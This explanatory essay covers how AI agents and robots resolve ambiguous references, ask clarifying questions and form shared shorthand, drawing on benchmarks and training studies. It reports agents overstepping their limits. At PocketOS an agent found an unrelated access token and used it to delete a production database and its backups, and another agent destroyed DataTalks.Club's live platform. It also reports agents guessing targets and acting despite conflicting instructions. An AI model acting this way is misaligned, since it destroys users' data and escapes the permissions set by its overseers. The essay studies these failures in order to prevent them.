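Dana means db-test-12, which is old to her because she has finished with it. An agent that went by creation date would delete the database her colleague needs. If it checked the logs first, it would see that db-test-07 is still in use, which makes db-test-12 more likely to be the one she means. But the logs can't confirm this, because Dana might want to delete db-test-07 without knowing that anyone uses it.

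The agent could ask, "Do you mean db-test-07 or db-test-12?" The names are exact, but they don't help Dana if she has forgotten which is which. She could answer more easily if the agent asked, "The one from 2024 that the nightly tests still use, or the one you made in June?" She would also learn about the nightly tests before she decides.

### What is easier than in a kitchen, and what is harder

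The agent can gather evidence far more easily than a robot that has to lean around a cereal box, because it can read dates, sizes and logs in seconds without interrupting Dana. It can also use exact identifiers, which work like the piece numbers in the puzzle of Poelitz and colleagues. An identifier determines which database a command will delete, but Dana may have meant a different one.

Some things can still be out of view. If the agent's login covers only one of the company's two accounts, it may find a single test database and have no reason to suspect a second, like the robot that could see only one mug.

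Mistakes are also harder to catch in time. Dana could watch the robot's arm and say "no, the red one", but she can't see a delete command going to the wrong database in time to stop it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database (the live one customers depend on) and the backups of PocketOS, a small software company. This took nine seconds, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). Some systems allow a more cautious first step. For example, Dana's agent could disconnect the database and delete it a week later if nobody has missed it.

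### Information never gathered, and information overlooked

Evidence that is easy to get helps only if the agent looks for it and uses it. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The shopping cart already holds three other items, so an agent that orders the whole cart without checking it will buy those too.

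To find out how common such mistakes are, they examined 30 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as email and shopping, and ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text.

| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never gathered the information | 11 | 8 |
| The agent had the information but overlooked it | 10 | 20 |
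| Something else | 9 | 2 |

In one case of the first kind, the agent had to delete a payment card from several apps. It deleted the card from one and assumed that no other app stored it.

The ACCORD system adds a second agent that steps in whenever the main agent is about to change something. This checker searches the earlier steps for relevant facts and looks up missing ones with read-only commands. It then approves or rejects the action. If it rejects it, it passes on only the evidence it found, not its reasoning. ACCORD also instructs the main agent to explore before acting and to inspect contents instead of guessing them.

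| AppWorld tasks completed | Standard tasks, without and with ACCORD | Harder tasks, without and with ACCORD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7%, 78.0% | 42.0%, 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1%, 92.3% | 73.4%, 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4%, 81.5% | 63.1%, 69.8% |

The instructions produced most of the improvement that Jiang and colleagues measured, although they regard the checker as the core of the system and the instructions as support. On the harder tasks, the instructions alone raised GPT-5-mini's score to 60.4%, and the checker added only 2.2 points. On the standard tasks, the instructions added 8.3 points and the checker 6.0.

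When and how the agent looked also mattered. Its score on the standard tasks fell slightly, to 61.9%, when its only extra instruction was to explore at the start. The score fell to 60.1% when the model instead criticised its own proposed actions.

In Dana's case, ACCORD would probably find both databases and the nightly tests, but it has no step for asking the user. If both databases still fit, the checker can only reject the deletion, and after a set number of rejections the agent's next action goes ahead anyway. If that action is a deletion, the agent should ask the user first.

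### Agents that guess

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when an instruction leaves something open. They took 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an outdated branch of code, and worded each in 32 ways while keeping the system and the correct action the same. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named the target and how much damage a mistake could do. Five combinations of model and agent software carried out the tasks without human approval.

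| | Target named exactly | Vaguest description of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Wrong target, when it acted | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Correct action and nothing more, when it acted | 67.9% | 8.6% |

Even a capable agent will often guess wrong when "the old one" fits several things, so the high error rate is a poor measure of skill. The agents' choice to act anyway in most of these runs is more revealing. They acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system (64.0%) as when the damage would stay contained (65.5%). Under the rule for when to ask, a larger possible loss should have made them much more cautious.

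The agents did ask more often as the target became vaguer. How often they asked depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in 1.7% of its runs in OpenCode, another coding agent.

The software around the model also affected how often it asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model a built-in way to ask the user questions. If so, developers could get an existing model to ask more questions without retraining it.

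### Knowing when not to act

An agent could avoid every wrong deletion by refusing to delete anything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

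| Pairs with both tasks right | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds of problem | 59.5% | 59.4% | 52.5% |
| A detail is missing, as in "send the patient's record" with no patient named | 69.4% | 55.3% | 60.5% |
| The action is ambiguous, as in "clean up my Gmail" | 33.3% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Evidence conflicts, as when the user says 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 36.7% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

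The problems with missing details are most like an uncertain reference, because the agent can't tell which patient the user means. Each kind of problem has only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little. But agents clearly did better overall on tasks they should carry out than on those they should not. Across 17 models, they handled 80.6% of the first group and 59.1% of the second.

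As in the study by Ji and colleagues, the possible consequences made little difference. Agents held back correctly in 58.5% of cases when the task would change something and in 61.8% when it only called for information.

Some of the problems appeared only while the agent was working. In 74% of the cases where the agent failed to hold back from these tasks, it had already seen the problem in a tool's output, a failure similar to the overlooked information in ACCORD. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

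Liu and colleagues count a refusal and a question as equally correct, but a good question helps Dana much more. It gets the right database deleted, while a refusal leaves her to work out what went wrong.

### When each partner controls part of the system

In the tests described so far, only the agent could change anything. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides control between the agent and a customer, played by GPT-4.1, in a simulation of telephone support. The agent can look up the customer's account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can see the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. The agent therefore has to refer to settings on a screen it can't see and rely on the customer to report what happened.

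GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these problems as the agent, and o4-mini solved 42%. When the agent also controlled the phone, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Dividing control doesn't explain all of that difference, because the agent that worked alone also received a summary of the problem and of what would count as solving it. Both models are from early 2025, and newer ones may lose less when control is divided.

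### One deletion, three mistakes

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to set up a second website in early 2026. The agent used Terraform, a tool that can create or destroy whole server setups, and destroyed the live course platform, including the backups and a database with two and a half years of records. Amazon's support staff restored the data about a day later.

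The error of reference was about what counted as a duplicate. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete, so it erased the live system when it should only have cleaned up duplicates. Grigorev and the agent could have agreed on the instruction to remove the duplicates even though the word "duplicates" referred to different things for each of them.

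A design error also contributed to the damage. According to Tom's Hardware, Grigorev had the new website share infrastructure with the old one to save money, although Claude had advised against it. With separate systems, the same mistaken reference might have affected only the new site. The agent also had access to the backups.

The final error was one of permission. Terraform can list the changes it plans to make before it carries them out. Grigorev writes, in a passage quoted in the online discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), that he let Claude Code run both steps instead of going through the plan himself. The plan is in effect a grounding act built into the tool. It shows what a command will affect while there is still time to object, but it works only if someone who knows which system is live reads it.

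A rule for asking clarifying questions might not have prevented this, because an agent that misunderstands the system may not notice any ambiguity. At PocketOS, the more obvious problem was permission. SecureWorld reports that the agent was working in a practice environment when a login failed, and then found an access token in an unrelated file. The agent shouldn't have been able to reach the live environment, however clearly the user had referred to the practice one.

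### What developers promise and what agents do

Anthropic writes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. As a separate safeguard, Claude Code by default needs the user's permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside the folder where it started, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*.

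A permission prompt is a poor substitute for a clarifying question, though. When Dana approves a command to delete db-test-07, she lets the agent run it, but she doesn't necessarily confirm that this is the database she meant. She may approve it even if she doesn't recognise the name. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of these prompts. Many users skip the prompts altogether. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%.

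Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well when a long programming task drifts off course, but not when a deletion takes nine seconds.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted in 7.1%.

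In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users pushed back against the agents' output in 45.7% of turns, often with corrections or reports of failures.

The two sources may disagree partly because they cover different agents and users and may count different things as asking. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 13% of these stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Neither source reports how often an agent asked which file or database the user meant, so the usage data can't show whether agents ask enough about references.

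The data suggest that agents could ask such questions before irreversible actions, where they matter most, without interrupting people often. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. If the same rate held in Claude Code, with about ten actions per message, an agent that confirmed the target of every irreversible action would interrupt Dana about once every 12 messages.

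## How can agents be trained to ask at the right time?

An agent could learn from experience when a question is worth asking, but questions are hard to reward. Suppose Dana asks the robot for "the mug with the logo" and it sees two that fit. As before, the right mug earns 1 point, the wrong one loses 1, and each question loses 0.1. The robot scores 0 on average if it picks a mug at once, and 0.9 if it asks first and then brings the right one. But if training scores each reply separately, guessing earns 0 on average and asking earns −0.1. Only the reply after the question gets credit for the right mug, so the robot learns to guess.

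Reinforcement learning researchers call this a credit assignment problem, because the reward arrives later than the step that made it possible. The remedies differ in how they credit the agent's question with part of that reward.

### Copying the right move

One remedy is to train the model without rewards, by having it imitate an oracle, a program that knows which object the user means. The oracle plays the game and records whether it asked or answered at each step, and the model learns to make the same choices. This works only where somebody knows the right move at every step. As Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out, imitation also treats an unnecessary question and a wrong answer as equally bad, since both differ from what the oracle did. If Dana gets busier and questions disrupt her more, a robot trained this way will ask as often as before.

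*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents ACT, a method for training a model to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. It starts from conversations labeled to show whether the assistant should have asked or answered. For each recorded reply, a larger model writes an alternative, following instructions to answer if the recorded reply asks and to ask if it answers. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the recorded reply and less likely to produce the alternative.

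The model also writes its own replies during training. If it makes the wrong move, its reply becomes the losing half of the pair. If it makes the right move, a simulated user responds and the conversation continues to its end. The reply then becomes the winning half if the final answer is good and the losing half otherwise, so a question is judged by the answer it leads to.

One test used financial tables. In one example, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, and the table had figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that had learned by imitation wrongly gave the 2019 figure. The ACT model asked which year the user meant and then gave the right figure. With only 50 training conversations, the imitation model scored 43.5 out of 100 on the answers it gave after asking a question, and ACT scored 57.2. Without the simulated endings, ACT scored 50.1.

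In a test on database queries, deciding whether to ask was easier than writing a correct query afterward. After 100 training conversations, the imitation model chose correctly between asking and answering 97% of the time, but only 34% of the queries it wrote after asking were right. ACT chose correctly 99% of the time, and 50% of the queries it wrote after asking were right.

### Judging a question by what follows

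Human raters could value clarifying questions properly if they saw the conversation that followed. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) applies this idea with simulated users who send the same request but mean different things by it. Each user answers the model's question and sees the final reply. The method ranks each question by the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

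Suppose five people ask for "the mug with the logo", and three mean the blue one and two mean the green one. Fetching the blue mug satisfies 60% of them, while asking which mug they mean can satisfy everyone. If all five mean the blue mug, fetching it and asking first do equally well, and the method breaks the tie in favour of acting. The model therefore also learns when not to ask.

In tests on ambiguous factual questions, this method raised the answer scores of three small models by 4% to 5% compared with training on ordinary preferences. Their decisions about whether to ask became 3% more accurate. Zhang and colleagues looked only one exchange ahead, so the method would still undervalue a question that helps only after a second question.

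Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead. They let a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns, several times over, and score the model's reply by the average result:

value of a reply = average of (task score − length penalty + engagement rating)

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

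Wu and colleagues report that training improved task performance by 18.5% compared with simply prompting the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, to ask questions. This is a relative improvement on low scores. The share of maths problems solved rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of working programs rose from 11% to 13%.

They also ran a study in which 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people finished in 10.4% less time. This is the only training method in this section with results from real users. But the reward favoured engaging conversation as well as good results, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better questions.

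### A shopping game with a price on questions

Khebour and Krishnaswamy used their shopping game to compare imitation with learning from rewards over whole dialogues. A shopper says something like "How much does that one over there cost?", and the agent must identify the object. It gets the conversation so far and a written list of candidates, with details such as brand, price, customer rating, size and position. On each turn it either names an object, which ends the game, or asks about one detail. It can ask up to three questions, and a scripted shopper always answers truthfully.

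The scoring is the same as in the mug example, so the average reward is:

reward = 2 × accuracy − 1 − 0.1 × average number of questions

An oracle that is given the right object counts how many questions each game needs. It keeps asking about the detail that best divides the remaining candidates until only one is left. Of the 782 ambiguous test games, 550 need one question and 184 need two. The other 48 need at least three or have candidates that no question can tell apart.

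Without training, Qwen2.5-7B asked a question in 51.9% of the games that didn't need one and didn't ask any in 73.9% of the ambiguous games. Its reward was 0.486, lower than the 0.584 it received when instructed to answer immediately.

The 51.9% overstates how often the model tried to clarify at the wrong time, because the researchers counted almost any reply that ended in a question mark, including offers to add something to the shopper's cart. In a separate set of games, 368 of the model's opening replies counted as questions. Of these, 234 were such offers or follow-ups, and only 6 asked which object the shopper meant, so the model's main failing was that it rarely tried to clarify. The researchers had told the model in its prompt that it was a shopping assistant, but not that it had to identify an object.

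Requiring the model to ask whenever its confidence in one candidate was below 0.6 helped somewhat. The model asked no unnecessary questions, but it still failed to ask in 40% of the ambiguous games.

### A writer, a list and a chooser

In most reinforcement learning methods, the same model decides whether to ask and writes the question, so correcting a bad decision also changes how it writes. The method that Khebour and Krishnaswamy propose, BACE, separates the two jobs:

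1. A model that has already learned to imitate the oracle writes one possible question and one possible answer. Its weights no longer change.
2. A program keeps a list of the objects that the shopper could still mean. After each reply, it strikes out those that don't match.
3. A small network, the chooser, estimates the total reward that each of the two messages would lead to. It takes into account how many candidates remain, how many questions the agent has used and how much uncertainty the proposed question would leave.
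4. The agent sends the message with the higher estimate.

Only the chooser learns from rewards. In its first 150 games, the researchers try both moves from each position, answering at once in one run and asking first in another. The difference between the results directly measures the value of asking. The chooser then plays about 11,000 games and adjusts its estimates to the rewards it receives.

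The researchers compared BACE with two existing methods, GRPO and ArCHer. Both started from the same imitation model as BACE but kept training it. In GRPO, the model plays each game several times, and training favours the attempts that scored above average. Everything the model wrote in one attempt gets the same credit, so a redundant question gets as much credit as a useful one in the same attempt. ArCHer adds a network that estimates the value of each message.

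| | Reward | One question needed | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 98% | 62% | 20% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 99% | 66% | 25% |
| Imitation alone | 0.938 | 98% | 86% | 48% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 98% | 85% | 56% |

The percentages show how often the agent asked exactly as many questions as the oracle and then named the right object. The last column includes the few games that no series of questions could settle.

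The GRPO and ArCHer agents mostly went wrong because they stopped asking questions too soon. In one game, a shopper asked about a grey jacket, and there were eight candidates. All four trained agents asked about the brand, which left five, and then whether the jacket was on the left or the right, which left two. The imitation and BACE agents asked one more question and found the jacket, while the GRPO and ArCHer agents guessed between the last two and got it wrong.

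### Why a near-tie with imitation matters

BACE's lead over imitation is tiny. A difference of 0.002 over 2,483 games amounts to two or three fewer wrong answers, and the lead in the last column of the table comes from four games out of 48.

The near-tie still matters because the two methods need different information. An oracle has to know the intended object and the remaining candidates at every step. Nobody in Dana's kitchen can supply that, but Dana can tell the robot whether it brought the right mug. If an agent can learn as much from such outcomes as from an oracle, it can also learn where there is no oracle. It can also adapt to a new penalty for asking questions, since the penalty is part of the reward. Learning from outcomes was far from certain to work, because GRPO and ArCHer ended up performing worse than the imitation model they started from.

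BACE doesn't fully establish this, because its writer learned from the oracle. But learning from rewards can partly make up for a weaker writer. A writer trained only on real shopping dialogues, without the 18,600 synthetic games the researchers had added, scored 0.908 by itself. With the chooser added, the score reached 0.945 after 2,000 games.

The game is also a limited test of judgment. More than 99% of BACE's decisions followed the rule "ask if more than one candidate is left." A programmer could have written that rule by hand, because in this game the benefit of a question that separates the candidates far outweighs the downside of asking it. The agent has to keep count of the candidates, but it rarely has to judge whether an informative question is worth asking.

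The agent can even partly infer how many questions a game needs. In games that need no question, the list contains only one object, so the agent can tell from its length whether to ask. An imitation model trained on only 150 games nearly always made this decision correctly. As with the database queries, following through was harder than deciding whether to ask. When a game took two or more questions, that model found the right object only 33% of the time, compared with 88% for the one trained on all the games.

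Training can also be unstable. One shorter run of BACE ended with a reward of 0.827 because the chooser's estimates for asking and answering had become so close that it kept switching between the two.

### Rewarding a question for the reply it gets

Instead of waiting for the end of the conversation, Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give each question its own reward. Their method, CIGAsk, measures how much the user's reply helps a frozen copy of the model predict the correct answer:

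gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

Suppose the copy gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 without the reply and 0.6 with it. The log probability rises by log 2, or about 0.69. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the question scores about 0.21. A vague question like "Could you provide more context?" usually gets a vague reply and scores almost zero.

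The copy stays frozen so that the standard doesn't change as the model learns. When Li and colleagues instead measured the gain with the model they were training, its final score was 0.607 rather than 0.795.

The model can earn this reward only by asking a question, so CIGAsk also rewards the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it doesn't ask about an ambiguous request or if it asks about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

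CIGAsk's tests involved answering questions from financial tables, written passages and general knowledge, with no objects in a scene. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that it started from scored 0.581 on the tables and never asked anything. The researchers then trained it with and without each reward:

| Rewards besides the final answer | Answer score | Asked, ambiguous requests | Asked, clear requests |
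|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Gain only | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus mainly taught the model to ask, and the gain made its questions more useful. But the model also asked about 26% of the clear requests. Since only about 16% of all requests were ambiguous, roughly three in five of its questions were unnecessary. With Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, the same method produced a model that asked about 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones, so fewer than one in five of its questions were unnecessary.

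CIGAsk scored 0.709 on the tables and ACT scored 0.681, both starting from the same model. The scores are weak evidence of which method is better, because ACT's result comes from 250 training conversations and CIGAsk had a training set of about 15,000 examples.

### Comparing the task with and without a question

CLEAT, the system of Huang and colleagues, measures how a question affects the agent's results on the task, because a reply can help predict an answer without improving what the agent does next. It runs the agent several times from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. Some runs begin with a particular question and its answer. In the others, the agent continues without them, though it may still ask something on its own. The value of the question is the difference between the average results of the two groups.

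If the robot brought the right mug in 90% of runs with the question and 70% without it, and each success counted as 1, the question would be worth 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Its value would be close to 0 if the robot would have asked the question anyway, and 0 if the robot ignored the answer.

A small controller learns to predict these values. When the agent is in use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is above zero. The agent learns from the same runs. As it improves, it may make better use of an answer or no longer need it, so the controller needs new comparisons throughout training. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller while the agent was still learning, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six settings.

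They also tried using information gain to choose which questions to practise on during training, which lowered scores by 0.8 to 11.7 points compared with using the predicted value. So the difference between learning more about a user and making a better choice matters in training too.

With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings the researchers tested, although the size of its lead varied a great deal:

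| Setting | CLEAT | Best of the other methods in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trips around a user's preferences | 63.7% | 50.5% |
| Judging whether an instruction needs clarification | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| Solving a phone problem with a customer | 24.9% | 24.2% |

The phone problems come from τ²-Bench, in which only the customer can see the phone's screen. This task is the most like Dana's situation of the three, and CLEAT's lead on it was smaller than the variation between runs.

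In a separate comparison, CLEAT was also better at judging whether an instruction needed clarification, scoring 84.0%, compared with 66.1% for ACT and 67.9% for CollabLLM. However, Huang and colleagues trained both of the other methods on fixed sets of preference pairs, while ACT normally updates its pairs with the model's own replies, so the comparison may understate how well ACT can perform.

### What changes when the partners have different views

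In the shopping game, the list of candidates always includes the object the shopper means. A robot has to build its own list from what it can see, so Dana's mug may be missing from it, and BACE's rule doesn't allow for that. More practice in the same game wouldn't correct the rule, because the right object is never missing from the list there.

Another problem is that BACE strikes out candidates permanently, so a single misleading answer can remove the right one. This doesn't show up in the game because the scripted shopper answers perfectly. About a third of BACE's questions were about position, such as whether an object was on the left or the right. These are safe in the game because the shopper and the agent use the same coordinates. But if Dana says "the left one" from her side of the counter, the robot may strike out her mug and become certain of the wrong one.

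The robot could keep a probability for each mug instead. If it thought there was a 20% chance that Dana's left was its right, her answer would leave it 80% sure. Under the rule for when to ask, that is low enough to justify another question, such as whether she means the mug by the window.

CIGAsk provides some evidence that agents learn to ask less often when the answers they get in training are unreliable. When Li and colleagues replaced the simulated user with a much smaller model, the agent learned to ask about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests, down from 87.3%, and its score fell to 0.677. In a check of eight cases, only one of the smaller model's replies matched what the user was supposed to mean. An agent trained with such a partner has little reason to ask. Learning which questions people can answer reliably would be more useful.

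The shopping game also used no images. The agent couldn't see colours, although about half of the ambiguous requests in the training games named a type, colour or pattern. Khebour and Krishnaswamy have not yet tested whether BACE still outperforms GRPO and ArCHer when the agent has to find the objects in a picture and may miss or mislabel some.

Researchers could train agents for these conditions by giving the simulated partner its own view. If the partner couldn't see the maker's name on a mug, asking about it would reduce the agent's reward by 0.1 and yield no information, so the agent would learn to ask about something else. The reward could still depend on the final choice, as it did when speakers learned from which balls were picked by listeners with a different viewpoint.

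The penalty for a mistake would need to vary too. The shopping game takes away 1 point for every wrong object, so an agent trained on it has no reason to treat Dana's tablets differently from her mugs. If the penalty changed from game to game and the agent knew how large it was, it could learn to ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm.

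## Should an agent develop shared shorthand with its partner, and can it learn to?

A well-timed question can settle which mug Dana means, but if she wants the same mug every morning, the robot shouldn't have to ask every time. They could agree on a short name for it. *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication* (Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a nurse who visits a patient at home. At first, the patient has to describe a medicine by its purpose, small blue bottle, label and the room it is in, but after a week "back meds" is enough.

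Whether such shorthand is worthwhile depends on how much it saves and how often it fails. Suppose a short name saves s seconds per use but raises the chance of a misunderstanding by f, and each misunderstanding costs m seconds. The average saving per use is then:

s − f × m

If s is 2 and m is 20, the name saves time as long as f is below 10 percentage points. If the pair take 10 seconds to agree on the name and it never fails, they recover that time after five uses. Mixing up Dana's 5 mg and 50 mg tablets would do far more harm than a 20-second delay, so a short name for them could be a bad idea even if f is tiny.

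Dana may forget a name she hasn't used for months, which raises f. It rises further if the robot uses the name with her sister, who never agreed to it. The formula also leaves out anyone else who has to follow the exchange, such as a carer who checks the robot's log to see which tablets it brought.

### What people do with a new partner

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested how far people rely on names they have agreed with someone else. In each of 32 groups, a director described 12 tangrams to one matcher for six rounds and then to a second matcher for six more. The groups differed in what the second matcher had seen and heard of the first six rounds:

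| Second matcher during the first six rounds | Words per figure, last round with the first matcher | Words per figure, first round with the second matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Sat silently beside the director and saw the figures | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| Saw the figures and heard everything over a video link | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Heard everything in the same room but couldn't see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| Did something else in another room | 8.2 | 30.4 |

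Hearing the names without seeing the figures did not help the matchers. Directors used even more words with them than with complete newcomers. The word counts include directors' answers to questions, so they reflect the matchers' confusion as well as the directors' caution.

The people on the video link had the same information as the silent companions beside the director, and the director knew it. But their first round with the director took 128 seconds, compared with 70 for the companions. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that directors were less sure what someone in another room had taken in. Similarly, if Dana replaces her robot and copies the old one's records across, the new robot may have every name on file, but she will start again with full descriptions unless she is confident that it does.

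People can return to the name they used with an earlier partner after working with someone else. *The Role of Metarepresentation in the Production and Resolution of Referring Expressions* describes a study by Stellmann and Brennan in which speakers spent four rounds with one partner and four with another, then went back to the first. They hedged when the second partner arrived. With the first partner again, they returned smoothly to the original name, although they had used a different one more recently. Seeing the old partner may have helped them remember it. Children as young as four also link the names they use for things to particular partners, according to research cited in *Global Similarities and Multifaceted Differences in the Production of Partner-Specific Referential Pacts*. A household robot could do the same by storing each name with the person who uses it.

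### How a private name becomes a common one

A community can share a name only if the name spreads beyond the pair that coined it. In *From partners to populations*, Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021) propose that people keep separate expectations about which names each partner will use, as well as a general expectation about everyone. One partner who says "the skater" may just be unusual, but if three partners say it, the next one probably will too.

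They tested this with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Everyone played 16 rounds with each of the other three members of their group, always with the same four tangrams. The competing accounts make different predictions:

| What speakers keep track of | When a new partner arrives | First descriptions for later partners |
|---|---|---|
| One vocabulary for everybody | Descriptions stay short | Short |
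| A separate vocabulary for each partner | Descriptions become long again | As long as for the first partner |
| Both | Descriptions become longer | Shorter with each new partner |

The results matched the last row. The first descriptions could also have become shorter just because speakers got better at describing tangrams. But pairs within a group increasingly used the same words, while different groups settled on different ones, which suggests that names were spreading from pair to pair.

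The same theory explains why speakers start with long descriptions. Suppose there are two mugs, and Dana thinks of hers as both "big" and "old". For each word, she is only 55% sure that the robot would apply it to her mug and not to the other one. If the two words are independent, her options are:

| | "The old one" | "The big old one" |
|---|---|---|
| The robot settles on the right mug | 55% | 30% |
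| The words conflict, so it can't tell | 0% | 50% |
| The robot settles on the wrong mug | 45% | 20% |

If the robot guessed whenever the words conflicted, it would pick the right mug 55% of the time with either phrase. The longer phrase is still better because in many cases where the robot would have confidently picked the wrong mug, it is unsure instead and can ask. Once the robot has picked the right mug a few times, Dana might be 95% sure of each word. Adding "big" then cuts the chance of a confident mistake only from 5% to about 0.3%, so she can usually drop it.

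### Models that could follow shorthand but didn't use it

In the 2019 study that opened with the nurse, an image-captioning network learned its partner's language by updating its weights during the game. Each of 57 people described four similar photographs to it over 24 rounds. After each round, a program adjusted the network to make the person's words more likely for the right picture. The program also trained it on parts of each description, such as "two men" from "two men are sitting on a bench", to prepare it for shorter versions.

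The model's accuracy rose from 37% to 93% (chance is 25%). People may also have adapted to the model, but that can't explain the improvement, because a copy with fixed weights stayed only slightly above chance on the same messages.

Learning from so few examples can damage a model's existing abilities. After adapting to one person, a version without safeguards became 10% less accurate on other sets of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues reduced this drop to 2% by penalising changes in how the model captioned unrelated images. In Dana's kitchen, the same penalty would let the robot learn what "Grandad's" means to her without forgetting how other people use the word.

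Later models can use earlier messages without changing their weights. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) gave five models recorded messages from human pairs, which became shorter as the game went on. When the pictures kept the same labels throughout, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus eventually identified every picture. They may have done this partly by matching new messages to old ones without using the pictures. When the labels changed every round, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%. Without the earlier messages, its accuracy fell from 88% to 84% as the messages got shorter.

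None of the five models Hua and Artzi tested shortened its descriptions unprompted. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer ones as the game went on, while the two open models mostly repeated themselves. When Hua and Artzi asked for shorter messages, the three stronger models complied but kept introducing new words, which makes the listener work out whether "the tall cup" is the same thing as last round's "white mug". The models settled on stable names only when the researchers also asked them to reuse their earlier words. GPT-5.5, a newer model, also kept its basket descriptions long until it was given blunt instructions to shorten them.

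### Rewarding the shortest description that works

Training can make such prompting unnecessary. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru and colleagues had two copies of Gemma-3-12B play simulated games with sets of four images. For each target, the speaker wrote four descriptions and the listener guessed from each. If the target were Dana's white mug, one set might look like this:

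| Description | Words | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "The tall white mug with the chipped handle" | 8 | Right |
| "The white mug" | 3 | Right |
| "The white mug by the sink" | 6 | Right |
| "The mug" | 2 | Wrong |

The shortest successful description, "the white mug", becomes the preferred reply, and training makes the speaker more likely to produce it than any of the other three attempts. One of the four attempts is then added to the game's history, and the pair move on to the next target. Each image returns several times, so the speaker learns that a phrase too short for the first round may be enough by the fifth. The method needs no recordings of people playing such games.

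The researchers then tested the speaker with human listeners on new images. On photographs, its messages shrank by 41% over a game while listeners' success rose by about 15%. On tangrams, messages shrank by 29% and success rose by about 27%. By the fourth repetition of an image, people responded 52% faster on photographs and 35% faster on tangrams. Familiarity with the pictures could explain some of this speedup, but on the last repetition people also responded faster to this model than to the untrained models or one trained only to succeed.

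Both parts of the reward, success and brevity, mattered. A speaker trained on success alone was more accurate with people, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during photograph games. Vaduguru and colleagues tested a speaker trained on brevity alone with model listeners but not with people. With that speaker, a GPT-5-mini listener's accuracy on photographs fell almost to chance.

The success-only speaker was more accurate, which suggests that shorthand reduces accuracy. As in the shopping game, the reward counted every error equally, so training did not encourage the model to use longer descriptions when mistakes mattered more.

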